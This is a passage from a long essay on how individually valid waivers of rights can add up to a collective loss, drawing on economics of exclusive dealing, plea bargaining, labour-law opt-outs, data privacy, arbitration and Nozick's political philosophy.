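Sellers can achieve a similar effect with a much simpler contract, in which customers agree not to buy from anyone else. Using such contracts purely to keep rivals out is called *naked exclusion*. Chicago school economists argued that this could not be profitable. Monopoly prices cost customers more than they earn the seller, so the seller could never afford to compensate customers for signing.

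That argument assumes that each customer can secure competition by refusing. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) argues that the assumption fails if a rival needs a minimum number of customers to produce efficiently. With 100 customers and a rival that needs 15, the monopolist has to sign up only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, since no rival will come anyway. If she expects them to refuse, she should also refuse. Both outcomes are stable, and the customers all prefer the second, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it.

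The seller can do better by approaching customers one at a time and in public. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, the seller needs 90 signatures out of 100, monopoly costs each customer 14, and exclusion earns the seller 10 per customer. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. If the seller instead pays 14 to each of the first 70, it spends 980 and needs 20 more signatures from the remaining 30 customers. It would pay 280 for these if it had to, because the remaining customers are worth 300 to it. The next customer can work out that refusing would not save her from the monopoly, so she signs for nothing, as do those after her, and the seller makes a net gain of 20.

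The firm is in an even stronger position with the veto. If everyone knows that ending the veto is worth more than $6 billion to the firm, the first holder it approaches also knows that it could still buy 600,000 waivers from the other 999,999 holders, so she has no reason to hold out for a good price. Neither does the next holder. The firm could get all the waivers it needs for next to nothing, with flat payments and no clause about pivotal waivers.

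Segal and Whinston (2000) corrected and extended this analysis. They showed that even when a seller makes all its offers at once, it may be able to guarantee success if it can offer customers different terms, by fully compensating just enough of them and offering the rest nothing. Economists often reserve the phrase "divide and conquer" for this strategy.

In their reply to Segal and Whinston, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), who proposed the theory, maintain that a firm normally cannot exclude rivals this way because the contracts cost too much. It works only under "certain limited conditions", in which firms need a minimum scale and customers expect the exclusion to succeed and cannot coordinate against it. They add that the three US Supreme Court cases most relevant to exclusive dealing do not fit these assumptions, and they oppose a blanket ban because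 such contracts often serve legitimate purposes. The veto has the required threshold by design, but whether it meets the other condition would depend on what the holders believed about one another.

### What people do in the laboratory

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the theory with people playing a seller and buyers. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk beforehand reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. When the seller could make different offers, talking protected buyers less, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers. An earlier version of the study (2008) also found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude profitably.

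In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) tested whether the order of the offers mattered. Each of 198 students in Copenhagen played one version of the game twenty times, in changing groups of one seller and two buyers. If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either signed, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus what it had paid. Exclusion reduced each buyer's earnings by 335 points, before any payment.

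| How the seller made its offers | Exclusion rate | Predicted rate | Average cost of exclusion | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 0–100% | 286 | 0–450 |
| Different offers at once | 59% | 100% | 254 | 0–336 |
| One after the other, first offer public | 81% | 100% | 248 | 0–1 |
| One after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 100% | 261 | 0–1 |

Letting sellers make different offers had no significant effect on its own, but letting them approach the buyers in sequence did. The sellers paid around 250 points, much more than the maximum of one point that the theory implies, but still less than the 670 points it cost the two buyers.

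First buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less. Boone and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people turn down a small share of a sum of money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. Pride may not be the whole explanation, though. In the public version, the second buyer signed only 51% of the time after the first refused, so a first buyer who refused could expect about 329 points on average, compared with at most 200 for one who accepted an offer of 35 or less.

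One refusal among a million would almost never have that effect, so the experiment probably overstates how much a firm would have to pay each holder. It still gives some reason to doubt that a penny would be enough. If 400,001 holders rejected a penny as an insult, the veto would survive.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) shows that divide and conquer fails in theory if buyers cannot see one another's offers, under two common assumptions about what a buyer infers from an unexpected offer. In the Copenhagen experiment, hiding the first offer made no significant difference, but the second buyer still knew whether the first had signed. Dal Bó's offers work even in private, because a holder with a dominant choice doesn't need to know what anyone else was offered.

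### Plea bargaining

In the United States, more than 90% of convictions in both federal and state courts come from guilty pleas. A defendant who pleads guilty waives the right to a trial, and prosecutors could not try everyone who now pleads. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2009), in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, ask how a prosecutor with limited resources can credibly threaten so many defendants with trial. If the defendants all refused to plead guilty, many would escape charges or receive lenient sentences, but they would have to coordinate. The prosecutor can also set their interests against one another by choosing when to make each offer and to whom.

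Suppose a prosecutor has 100 defendants and can hold ten trials. Each defendant would get five years if tried, and the prosecutor offers two years for a plea. If everyone refused, each would face a one in ten chance of trial, or half a year in prison on average. But the prosecutor publicly ranks the defendants and promises to try the ten highest on the list who refuse. The top ten know they will be tried if they refuse, so they take the two years. All ten trial slots are still free, so the next ten face the same choice and also plead guilty. This continues until all 100 have pleaded guilty, and the prosecutor never holds a trial.

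Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that many defendants threatened with trial would never get one if enough defendants refused plea offers. Most debate about whether plea bargaining is fair assumes instead that a defendant who refuses will go to trial. Defenders say the offer gives him an additional option, and critics say the threat of trial coerces him. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's account fits the pattern of the veto, except that each plea frees resources for use against someone else, so it can harm other defendants well before the number of pleas reaches any threshold.

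*Plea Bargaining 201* (2009), a post on the criminal-law blog Simple Justice, objects that the model leaves out the defence lawyer, who should know how few cases the prosecutor can try and raise this in any discussion of an offer. That would help a client whom the prosecutor was unlikely to try anyway. It does much less for a client at the top of the prosecutor's list, and a lawyer who owes that client loyalty can hardly advise him to risk five years for the benefit of the others. Lawyers who represent many defendants at once come closest to being able to organise a collective refusal, but their duty to each client may prevent them from doing it.

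Baker and Mezzetti's *Prosecutorial resources, plea bargaining, and the decision to go to trial* presents a different model, in which the defendant knows what resources the prosecutor has. All innocent defendants and some guilty ones reject the offer, so only guilty defendants accept it. Pleas then help separate the guilty from the innocent, and the model explains them without a failure to coordinate. The high share of convictions by plea is compatible with both models, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

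Even if Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar are right, the comparison with the veto has limits. The public might be worse off if guilty defendants coordinated successfully. Prosecution also puts defendants under a kind of pressure that the bus driver didn't face. Plea bargaining is therefore better evidence that one party can exploit a lack of coordination than that it can do so using only valid waivers.

### Why votes may not be sold

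Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, even when the seller is well informed and glad to have the money. One explanation is that a vote's price would reflect the tiny chance that it decides the election, while the result affects everyone. A rival buyer could bid the price up. Dal Bó notes that costless capture disappears when there are several buyers, but can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

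*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004) models an election in which two parties take turns openly raising their bids for votes. If voters care about money and the result but hardly at all about how they themselves vote, the party with the larger budget wins and pays almost nothing. The poorer party knows it would be outbid, so it gains nothing by forcing up the price. If the parties can only promise benefits that they will deliver after winning, voters' preferences affect the outcome much more, and some voters receive substantial promises. This is one reason to treat a campaign promise differently from cash for a vote.

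The same paper describes a case where buying votes does no harm overall. If voters fund the parties themselves, and those who care more about the result give more, the party whose victory would benefit voters most in total can end up with the larger budget. This would protect the veto holders only if they could raise money together, which is again a coordination problem.

The secret ballot supports the ban by making it hard for a seller to prove how she voted. Under Dal Bó's assumptions, rigging an open general election costs the buyer nothing, while to rig a secret one the buyer must compensate a majority. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) wrote in 1881 that bribery had been "rampant in the days of open elections" and hoped that the ballot had largely reduced it.

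## How other people's waivers weaken the rights of those who keep them

A firm that plans its offers well can get people to give up a shared protection for almost nothing. But other people's waivers can also hurt someone who keeps her right, even if nobody planned it. They may make her more expensive to deal with than her neighbours, reveal what she wanted to keep private, or leave her relying on a court that hardly anyone uses. She still holds her right in full, and nobody has broken a duty to her, but the right is less useful to her than before.

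### Competing with people who waive

Suppose a right to paid rest costs an employer $1,000 a year for each worker. One worker values the right at $1,500 and her neighbour at $600. If the law allows waivers, the employer can pay the neighbour $700 to give it up. He gains $100 and the employer saves $300. But the worker who keeps the right then costs $300 a year more to employ than he does. Unless she accepts $300 less in pay, the employer has a reason to hire him first. If many people are willing to waive, the payment might fall towards $600, and her disadvantage would grow towards $400.

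This is how competition normally works. A shop that opens on Sundays takes customers from one that stays closed, and few people think the second shopkeeper has a complaint. The $300 the worker loses goes to the employer, so there may be no loss overall. Anyone who objects to the neighbour's waiver therefore has to explain why people shouldn't have to compete over this particular right.

The labour lawyer Guy Davidov, in *Nonwaivability in Labour Law* (2020), offers one. He asks why the law should stop an employee who really does want to waive a right, and part of his answer is harm to others, whom he divides into three groups:

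- *The employee's family* may see less of him if he waives a limit on his hours. Davidov thinks it would be hard to overrule him for their sake, because he is not just a means of supporting them.
- *Other employees*, at the same firm or elsewhere in the sector, may find that employers now expect the same of them.
- *Society at large* may have to support someone who waived his pension. A waiver of protection against discrimination also sets back a wider social goal.

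The second group matters most here. Davidov accepts that other employees are in principle free to refuse, but he expects them to face strong pressure, which is bad for them even if they resist it. He calls the result a race to the bottom, and considers it unfair because it takes conditions below the level society considers acceptable. This answers the comparison with Sunday opening, as long as society has set such a level. The argument is for lawmakers deciding whether to allow waivers, and it doesn't show that the neighbour was wrong to accept the $700.

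Davidov also admits that whether a particular waiver affects the market is often hard to know. When in doubt, he would keep the protection (though he would allow some waivers on conditions), partly because he expects acceptable waivers to be much rarer than unacceptable ones. That reason is weaker if every waiver is informed and voluntary, because the lawmaker would then be refusing many sound bargains to prevent a harm she can't be sure of.

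The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the status of willing workers in *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985). The foundation was a religious body that ran commercial businesses, and its "associates" worked for benefits in kind instead of cash wages, according to the Department of Justice's brief, *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation, et al., Petitioners v. Raymond J. Donovan*. The Court held unanimously that federal minimum wage and overtime rules covered the associates even if they did not consider themselves employees, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

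The Court was partly concerned that an exception for volunteers would let employers push other workers into calling themselves volunteers. It also expected such an exception to drive down wages in competing businesses. The second concern applies even if every associate is sincere. A business that pays in food and lodging can undercut one that pays the minimum wage, whose workers may then lose hours or jobs even though they have waived nothing.

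The same concern applies to smaller waivers. The US Department of Labor's *Solicitor of Labor Enforcement Report* for 2024 describes an arbitration agreement that gave workers six months to bring a wage claim, instead of the law's minimum of two years. The department argued in court that such terms defeat the law's aims of protecting workers from poor conditions and employers from unfair competition. The appeals court decided the case on other grounds but repeated that workers generally cannot waive the statutory wage, even indirectly.

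### The British 48-hour week

Since 1998, British law has limited the average working week to 48 hours, normally measured over 17 weeks, unless the worker agrees in writing to work more. The European directive behind the limit permitted this opt-out. Employers have to keep records of who has signed, but the main evidence from the early years covers employers' use of opt-outs and the hours people worked, rather than the number of workers who signed. *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week* (Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs, 2004) cites a survey of around 300 employers in which two-thirds of the engineering firms used individual opt-outs, as did about half of the employers in printing, health and retail. In spring 2001, 16% of all employees and 22% of full-time employees worked more than 48 hours a week. Government researchers estimated that ending the opt-out would affect about three million people, although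 some probably fell under a separate exemption for people whose hours nobody measures.

In 2002, Barnard and colleagues held forty interviews with managers, unions, employers' organisations and others. They also studied thirteen employers, chosen to cover a range of situations rather than to be statistically representative. Employers saw the opt-out as the most convenient way to avoid the limit, and the directive had so far done little to change a culture of long hours. Barnard and colleagues attribute that culture to employers' perceived need for flexibility and workers' wish for more money or status.

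The British opt-out seems to have kept a new limit on working hours from having much effect, rather than weakening a protection that already worked. Davidov says waivers have made the limit "virtually meaningless", but long hours were common before it existed. In 1988, ten years before the limit, more than 41% of British men worked 46 hours a week or more, compared with 23% across the European Community. The share of employees working over 48 hours had been rising since the early 1980s, and it fell slightly in each year from 1998 to 2001.

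None of these figures show whether workers who refused to sign lost offers because of it. That would require comparing people who signed with similar people who didn't. Personnel Today's *British workers oppose moves to end the UK's opt-out* reports the closest thing to direct evidence of pressure, a survey of people working long hours. Seven in ten said working more than 48 hours was partly or entirely their own choice, but 30% reported some compulsion, up from 11% in 1998.

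Davidov's argument would predict that increase, since refusing gets harder once signing is normal. But the increase could also mean that many of the waivers were never valid. Davidov believes that many British employees signed involuntarily, and that the legal ban on punishing those who refuse has little effect because it costs so much to enforce. He and Niezna later argued in *Consent in Contracts of Employment* that consent at work always mixes choice with coercion. The British case therefore can't show how much harm would remain if all the waivers were valid.

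Other countries have also begun to allow waivers. Davidov's examples include a Brazilian reform that lets graduates above a certain salary waive rights to overtime and rest periods, and a Hungarian law that raised the limit on overtime for workers who agree to it individually. A 2013 British law allowed employees to give up rights, including protection against unfair dismissal, in return for at least £2,000 of shares in their company.

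*Non-Waivability in Labour Law*, a journal issue edited by Davidov and Estlund (2025), calls the ban on waivers a "foundational principle in transition" and includes a study of how individual and collective agreements have relaxed mandatory rules in Japan. Their introduction still starts from the idea that employees can't consent to waive statutory rights, which they describe as almost a truism among labour lawyers. The change so far seems marginal, and it is uneven. *Nonwaivability of Labour Rights, Individual Waivers and the Emancipatory Function* (2023) finds fewer individual waivers in Germany and attributes this to the strong collective tradition behind German labour law.

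This spread is weaker evidence for a race to the bottom than it might appear. The legislatures and courts that permitted these waivers may have had reasons unrelated to what workers in other countries had signed.

Harm from competition should be fairly easy to reverse. The worker in the first example is at a disadvantage only while her neighbour is allowed to waive, so a ban would end it immediately. Working practices take longer to change. Barnard and colleagues mention a printing company that had to set up a permanent night shift to replace the long hours when it gave up opt-outs. They doubted that ending the opt-out alone would make much difference, because British workplaces relied on individual bargaining and were badly placed to adopt the continental approach.

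### What one person's data reveal about another

Privacy can lose value even for someone who isn't competing with anyone, because facts about one person are often evidence about another. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model a platform that buys personal data to estimate something about each user. They measure what the platform learns about a person by how much the data reduce the average squared error of its estimate.

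Suppose a firm wants to estimate the health of two sisters, and the correlation between their health is 0.9. Each sister's medical record contains as much random noise as real information. The model's formulas then give how much the firm learns about the younger sister.

| Who shares a record | Reduction in the firm's error about the younger sister |
|---|---|
| Neither sister | 0% |
| Only the older sister | 40.5% |
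| Only the younger sister | 50% |
| Both sisters | 62.7% |

Her own record removes half of the error because it is half noise. Her sister's record removes 0.9² × 50%, or 40.5%. Once the firm has her sister's record, her own removes only another 22.2 percentage points, because the two records contain much of the same information.

Suppose the younger sister would lose $200 if the firm knew everything about her health, and proportionately less if it knew only part. While her sister's record is private, refusing to share her own saves her $100. Once her sister has shared, the younger sister has lost $81 of privacy, and refusing saves her only about $44. She has waived nothing, but her right is now worth less than half as much to her. She might reasonably sell her record for $50, though she would have refused $90 before her sister shared.

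Falling prices can make a harmful trade profitable. Suppose both sisters feel this way about their privacy, and the firm would gain only $100 from knowing everything about either of them. One record would cost the firm $100 and bring in about $90 from what it revealed about both sisters, so the firm wouldn't buy just one. If it buys both, each sister will accept about $44, and the firm pays about $89 for information worth $125 to it. Each sister loses $125 of privacy, which leaves her about $81 worse off. The firm makes about $37, so the three of them together are about $125 worse off than if nobody had traded.

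The sisters could avoid this by both refusing. Each would want $100 for her record if she expected the other to refuse, so at $44 two refusals are as stable as two sales. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers. But the younger sister can lose her $81 even without a failure to coordinate, because an older sister who doesn't care about privacy will sell no matter what the younger one does.

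Acemoglu and colleagues find that a main source of inefficiency in data markets is correlation between the data of people who value privacy differently. Some people value their privacy more than the platform values their data. The market is efficient if their data are uncorrelated with anyone else's. If their data are correlated with those of people who care less about privacy, the market is inefficient once they value their privacy highly enough, and in some cases total welfare would be higher with no data market at all. In an example with two communities of ten people, fairly small correlations between the communities are enough for this.

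In the model, the younger sister's price fell from $100 to $44 even though she cared about privacy as much as before. Users' willingness to hand over data for little or nothing is therefore weaker evidence that they don't much value their privacy than some people take it to be. People who sell some other protection cheaply may likewise be responding to what others have already given away.

Other people's disclosures don't always do harm, though. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm that passes data about its own customer to a second seller. In one example, an insurer charges 3 if it believes there is more than a one in three chance that a customer values generous cover highly, and 1 otherwise. If someone else's data raise its estimate for a similar customer from 30% to 36%, her price rises from 1 to 3. If they lower it from 36% to 30%, her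 price falls from 3 to 1. Sun concludes that such disclosures harm customers who already had good terms and help those who would otherwise have paid too much.

In Sun's model, the effect disappears if the sellers who use the data face perfect competition, because prices then no longer depend on what sellers believe about a customer. This is consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because those platforms compete to *collect* data. The users in their model may also want privacy for reasons unrelated to prices, such as hiding dissident activity. A more competitive insurance market wouldn't help a dissident whose friends have revealed whom she meets.

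Much of this damage would remain even if people stopped sharing. The older sister can refuse to share anything new, but the firm still has what it learned from her record. A law could require the firm to delete the record, but the firm might already have used it to set a price or turn someone down. Some information, such as a person's taste in clothes, may go out of date within a few years, but an inherited disease risk lasts for life. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform people's data to remove its correlation with other people's data before a platform receives it. This would limit new leaks but could not undo old ones.

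### Courts that fewer people use

When a worker sues her employer and the judge publishes a ruling, other workers learn how the law applies to them without sharing the cost or risk of the case. If she has agreed to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, they lose the benefit of any case she would have brought.

In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld agreements in which employees give up their right to go to court, and with it the chance to sue together in a class action. Davidov describes this as, in effect, a waiver of access to justice that makes labour rights extremely difficult to enforce. An American worker can therefore waive the usual ways of claiming the minimum wage, even though she can't waive the minimum wage itself. She may not mind much when she takes the job, since most people don't expect a dispute with a new employer.

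People who keep the right to sue may depend on others keeping it too. Suppose an employer owes each of 1,000 workers $300 in overtime. A class action for $300,000 would probably attract a lawyer. If 980 of the workers have signed arbitration clauses, the other twenty can claim only $6,000 between them, which is unlikely to cover the cost of a lawsuit. The twenty still have the right to sue, but it may be worth nothing in practice.

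Arbitration clauses also reduce the supply of published rulings. If 10,000 disputes arise each year and one in a hundred would normally end in a published ruling, the courts would publish a hundred rulings a year. If half of the workers sign arbitration clauses, the courts still publish about fifty, which may be enough to settle most of the important questions. If 99% sign, the courts publish about one. The early waivers therefore do little harm and the later ones do a lot, though there is no single point at which the courts stop working. Even if we know how many rulings are lost, their value is uncertain, because some would have gone against workers and employers could always avoid a bad precedent by settling a case they expected to lose.

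The number of arbitration clauses doesn't by itself measure this harm, because a worker who has signed one can still take a claim to an arbitrator. A small number of arbitration claims wouldn't prove much either, because the clauses might discourage workers from claiming, disputes might settle early, or there might be few disputes. To tell these apart, one would have to know how often similar workers without such clauses go to court.

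Mass arbitration is the main evidence against the view that these clauses end enforcement. In a mass arbitration, lawyers file individual claims for thousands of people at once, relying on clauses that make the company pay the arbitration fees. If the fees were $1,500 per claim, 3,000 claims would cost the company $4.5 million before an arbitrator heard any evidence. A company facing that bill has a strong reason to settle and may come to prefer the class action it wanted to avoid.

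Mass arbitration, the filing of many individual claims at once, can restore much of the pressure on employers. But it does little to produce rulings that other workers can rely on, since arbitrators usually decide in private and their decisions don't bind other arbitrators. It also depends on lawyers who can find thousands of clients with similar claims, so it offers little to a worker whose complaint is unusual. Companies can redraft their clauses to reduce the pressure, for example by requiring arbitrators to hear the claims in small batches.

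Public enforcement fills part of the gap. The Department of Labor says that private arbitration agreements don't bind it, and that its lawyers may be the only realistic way for some workers to get a remedy. When the department goes to court, any ruling it wins is public. But it relies on workers to report violations, and the number of cases it brings depends on its budget and the administration in office.

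Some American courts have refused to enforce waivers that would remove a remedy other people share. In a 2023 case about an employee benefit plan, a federal appeals court held that an arbitration agreement is unenforceable if it prevents members from seeking relief for the whole plan. If such a claim succeeds, it can benefit every member, including those who would never have sued.

If employers dropped their arbitration clauses, workers could sue again immediately, but the courts would need years to build up a new body of rulings, and lawyers who had moved to other work would have to be persuaded to return. This recovery is possible as long as the courts still exist, but a more specialised institution might close before people took back their waivers. Suppose a government set up a tribunal to hear human complaints against AI-run firms, and most people waived their right to use it. A few years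 later, officials looking for savings could point to how few people used it and close it. People who had kept their right to complain would then have nowhere to take a complaint, and neither would anyone who later took back a waiver.

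## Does anyone have a claim that others keep their rights?

The 400,000 holders who kept their shares turned down the firm's money and ended up under the same new rules as the people who took it. They may well feel wronged, but it is hard to say by whom. One argument implies that nobody has wronged them:

- A right includes the power to waive it.
- If each waiver in a set is permissible, the whole set is permissible.
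- Nobody has a claim that other people hold on to their rights.

If all this is true, a collective loss can be a great misfortune without being an injustice, and a law against the waivers would restrict people who had done nothing wrong.

### The case from autonomy

The libertarian Robert Nozick defended something close to each premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, so he could hardly object to the sale of one share in a veto. He also believed whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

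Nozick supports the last premise with an example about marriage. Twenty-six men and twenty-six women all want to marry, and the members of each sex rank the other in the same order. The top-ranked man and woman marry each other, so the next man and woman can't have their first choices. This continues until the last two have only each other. Nozick says their choice to marry is still voluntary, because everyone who narrowed their options acted within their rights. A holder who keeps her share seems to be in the same position, because other people worsened her options only by disposing of what was theirs.

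Hillel Steiner's *An Essay on Rights* (1994) gives the argument a more formal basis. Steiner is a will theorist, so he accepts the first premise. He also requires rights to be *compossible*, meaning that everyone could fulfil all the corresponding duties at once. If rights are compossible, people who stay within their own rights cannot violate anyone else's, no matter how many of them act.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg compares personal autonomy to a state's sovereignty over its territory. A state may govern itself badly without giving its neighbours a right to step in, and a competent adult may make foolish decisions about her own life. But this sovereignty covers only decisions that mainly concern the person making them. Feinberg would let the law stop conduct that harms others, and by harm he means a setback that also wrongs them. He can therefore defend the bus driver's waiver only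 if nobody had a claim that she keep her share, which is the point in dispute.

Nozick even imagined an aggregate loss made up of sales. In his story, which *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, recounts, people in a minimal state sell shares in themselves to raise money. The buyers get a say over parts of the sellers' lives, and eventually everyone owns a share in everyone else. Nozick plainly expected readers to dislike this result. The Fraser Institute takes the story to show that growing government power leads to violations of rights. But if every sale was valid, the autonomy argument implies that these people have only made themselves worse off.

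### Rights that nobody may give up

The usual objection to letting people waive their rights is that some rights are inalienable. John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave. Society normally leaves a person's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all his future liberty in one act, so that reason does not apply to his choice.

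Later writers give different reasons. Arthur Kuflik's *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984) holds that nobody can give up the responsibility to judge for himself whether his actions are right, as a promise of total obedience would require. Samuel Freeman points out in *Illiberal Libertarians* (2001) that a slavery contract involves more than the two people who make it, because it works only if courts enforce it and everyone else respects the master's title. A liberal society can decline to do either.

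*Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement* reports that Nozick later said he had never been convinced by his view of slavery contracts but couldn't see how to avoid it. The paper suggests he could avoid it by basing self-ownership on people's continuous creation of themselves, rather than on a past act of self-creation. The value of that continuing activity would then count against enslaving anyone, including oneself. The paper concedes that self-ownership does not logically require this conclusion.

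The line is harder to draw than it looks, as David Ellerman tried to show with a hoax. In 1982 he wrote under a pseudonym and pretended to agree with Nozick. He later explained in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* that he wanted to show how superficial the usual liberal arguments against selling oneself were, since the same liberals accept contracts to rent oneself out to an employer.

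These arguments give little reason to block the bus driver's waiver. She keeps nearly all her freedom, so Mill's reason doesn't apply, and she has promised nobody obedience. Freeman's argument comes closer to applying, since the driver's waiver has an effect only because officials stop counting her share. But a state has a much stronger reason to refuse to help enslave someone than to refuse to remove a name from a register.

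The philosopher G. A. Cohen suggests a different purpose for inalienability in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*. By forbidding slavery, he writes, the law excludes the "formation of a set of persons" who are legally obliged to work for others. On this reading, the law's purpose concerns a status as well as the individuals who might enter it. This makes the argument more relevant to human standing, which is also a status. But a single slave creates the status of slave, while the veto still works after one person waives their share.

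### Parents' consent in *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic*

Courts sometimes refuse to accept a waiver, whatever its quality. In the late 1990s, eighteen Roma children from the Czech city of Ostrava were in special schools meant for children with mental disabilities, which taught a more basic curriculum. According to a survey of head teachers, 50.3% of the city's Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The government argued that the children had done badly on psychological tests and that their parents had agreed to the placements.

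The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the government by thirteen votes to four in *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic* (2007). One of its two reasons for disregarding the parents' consent was that the consent was poor. The parents had signed a pre-completed form that contained nothing about the alternatives, and the Court doubted that they could weigh all the consequences. *DH and Others v Czech Republic*, a commentary on the case, reports that when the authorities told parents in 1999 that they could transfer their children back to ordinary schools, the parents of four of the children promptly did so.

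The other reason would apply even to perfect consent. The Court held that nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination, because such a waiver would be "counter to an important public interest". It said little about that interest beyond the fundamental importance of the ban on racial discrimination.

The International Federation for Human Rights, which intervened in the case, thought that all the Roma parents probably wanted integrated schools, but that each was unsure what the others would choose. An ordinary school could be a hostile place for a Roma child with few Roma classmates, so most parents chose the security of a special school, where most pupils were Roma. Each such choice meant fewer Roma classmates for any Roma child who went to an ordinary school. The federation even said that the parents' consent bound every child in the Roma community.

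The parents were in a similar position to the customers who sign exclusive contracts because they expect the others to sign. The Court recognised that the parents faced a dilemma, but treated this as a further defect in their consent. It did not consider how many parents could agree before their choices closed off integrated schooling for the rest. Its ruling would seem to cover even a single family in a town where every other Roma child attended an ordinary school.

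Judge Borrego Borrego, one of the four dissenters, found the ruling insulting because, in his view, it declared all Roma parents unfit to educate their children. His complaint has some force against the Court's doubts about what the parents could understand, but less against the public-interest reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's competence. On that reasoning, the Court was stopping the state, which had benefited from the signatures, from using them as a defence for its own discrimination.

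### The performer in *Wackenheim v. France*

From July 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, let customers at discotheques throw him short distances onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events. A court in Versailles annulled the ban, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, restored it. It held that the attraction offended human dignity, that dignity is part of public order, and that a mayor could therefore ban the event even if local circumstances did not require it. The company that ran the events gave up the business, and Wackenheim lost his job.

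Wackenheim took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which decided it in 2002 (*Manuel Wackenheim v. France*). He said there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The Committee rejected most of his claims on procedural grounds and decided only whether the ban was discriminatory. It found that the ban singled out people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that the ban was necessary to protect public order, including human dignity. The Committee accepted dignity as a justification for treating Wackenheim differently but never ruled on whether he had a general right to waive it, so the decision is weaker authority for overriding consent than people sometimes suppose.

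*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a conflict between two ideas of human rights, one based on dignity and the other on agency. The case is difficult partly because it isn't clear whose dignity was at stake. If it was Wackenheim's own, the state overruled him about his own life, and Feinberg's objection applies in full. But France also argued that it would be shocking to abandon respect for the individual for one man's material interests, "to the detriment of the overall community to which the author belongs".

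If that community means other people with dwarfism, the ban has a more promising defence. Customers who had paid to throw Wackenheim might show less respect to the next person with dwarfism they met, who had agreed to nothing. This defence would need evidence that the shows had changed someone's behaviour, and the Committee cited none. The number of shows would also matter, but the Council of State's reasoning gave it no weight.

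### Stopping everyone or stopping too many

Both rulings support a rule that no one may waive the right, whereas an argument from aggregate loss supports a limit on how many people may. If a right is inalienable, a waiver has no effect, whatever other people do, because of the kind of right it is. Under a limit, holders can have the power to waive, but it depends on how many others have already done so. A waiver signed on Monday may be effective and an identical one signed on Thursday void, because other people signed in between.

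The difference affects how many people the rule stops from waiving. Suppose 700,000 veto holders want to sell. A complete ban and a limit of 500,000 sales would both save the veto, but the ban would stop all 700,000 people from selling, while the limit would stop only 200,000. Anyone who wants the complete ban therefore has to explain what is wrong with the other 500,000 waivers. Aggregate loss can't explain it if the loss occurs only once waivers pass a threshold. The reasoning in *D.H.* can, because a state that discriminates against even one consenting family has arguably already done something wrong.

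So the bus driver has the power to waive her share. Some other rights are inalienable, but that is no reason to think this one is.

### The last taker and the first

Nozick's own book poses a problem for the second premise of the autonomy argument. John Locke held that a person could acquire unowned land by working on it, provided he left "enough and as good" for others. Nozick considers an argument that this condition would rule out private property altogether.

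Z is the first person who finds nothing left to take. Y took the last available piece, which made Z worse off, so Y wasn't allowed to take it. That means X, who took the piece before, left Y with nothing he was allowed to take. This made Y worse off, so X's taking was wrong too. The same reasoning makes each earlier taking wrong, back to that of A, the first taker, who had the whole world to choose from.

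A version of this argument applies to waivers. Suppose that, to protect the veto, a law forbids any waiver that makes another holder worse off. The 600,000th waiver would end the veto, so the law forbids it. The 599,999th person to sign then uses the last permitted waiver, and everyone after her loses the chance to sell. If that counts as being made worse off, the law forbids her waiver too, and by the same reasoning every earlier one, back to the first.

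Y's taking may deprive Z of the chance to own something, or of the use of something he could previously use freely. Nozick avoids the problem because his weaker condition, the *proviso*, forbids only the loss of use. If Z can still use other things as before, Y has done nothing wrong, and there is no objection to carry back to earlier takings. By the same rule, a veto holder can complain about losing the veto's protection but not about losing the chance to sell it. The first 599,999 waivers are then permissible.

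The escape works less well for losses that build up steadily. Nozick admits that users may suffer from crowding as less remains unowned, and that takers might have to stop well before everything is owned. In the shared legal defence example, even the first waiver breaches a strict version of the proviso.

Nozick then extends the proviso to sales. If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may appropriate some of it and buy up the rest. He imagines a buyer who makes "simultaneous secret bids" to the separate owners, each of whom sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. The firm did something very similar with its letters. Nozick says that the buyer's original appropriation combined with all the later transfers violates the proviso, though he doesn't conclude that the original appropriation was wrong. Nozick, a leading defender of property rights,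 thus accepts that steps which are individually permissible can be impermissible together.

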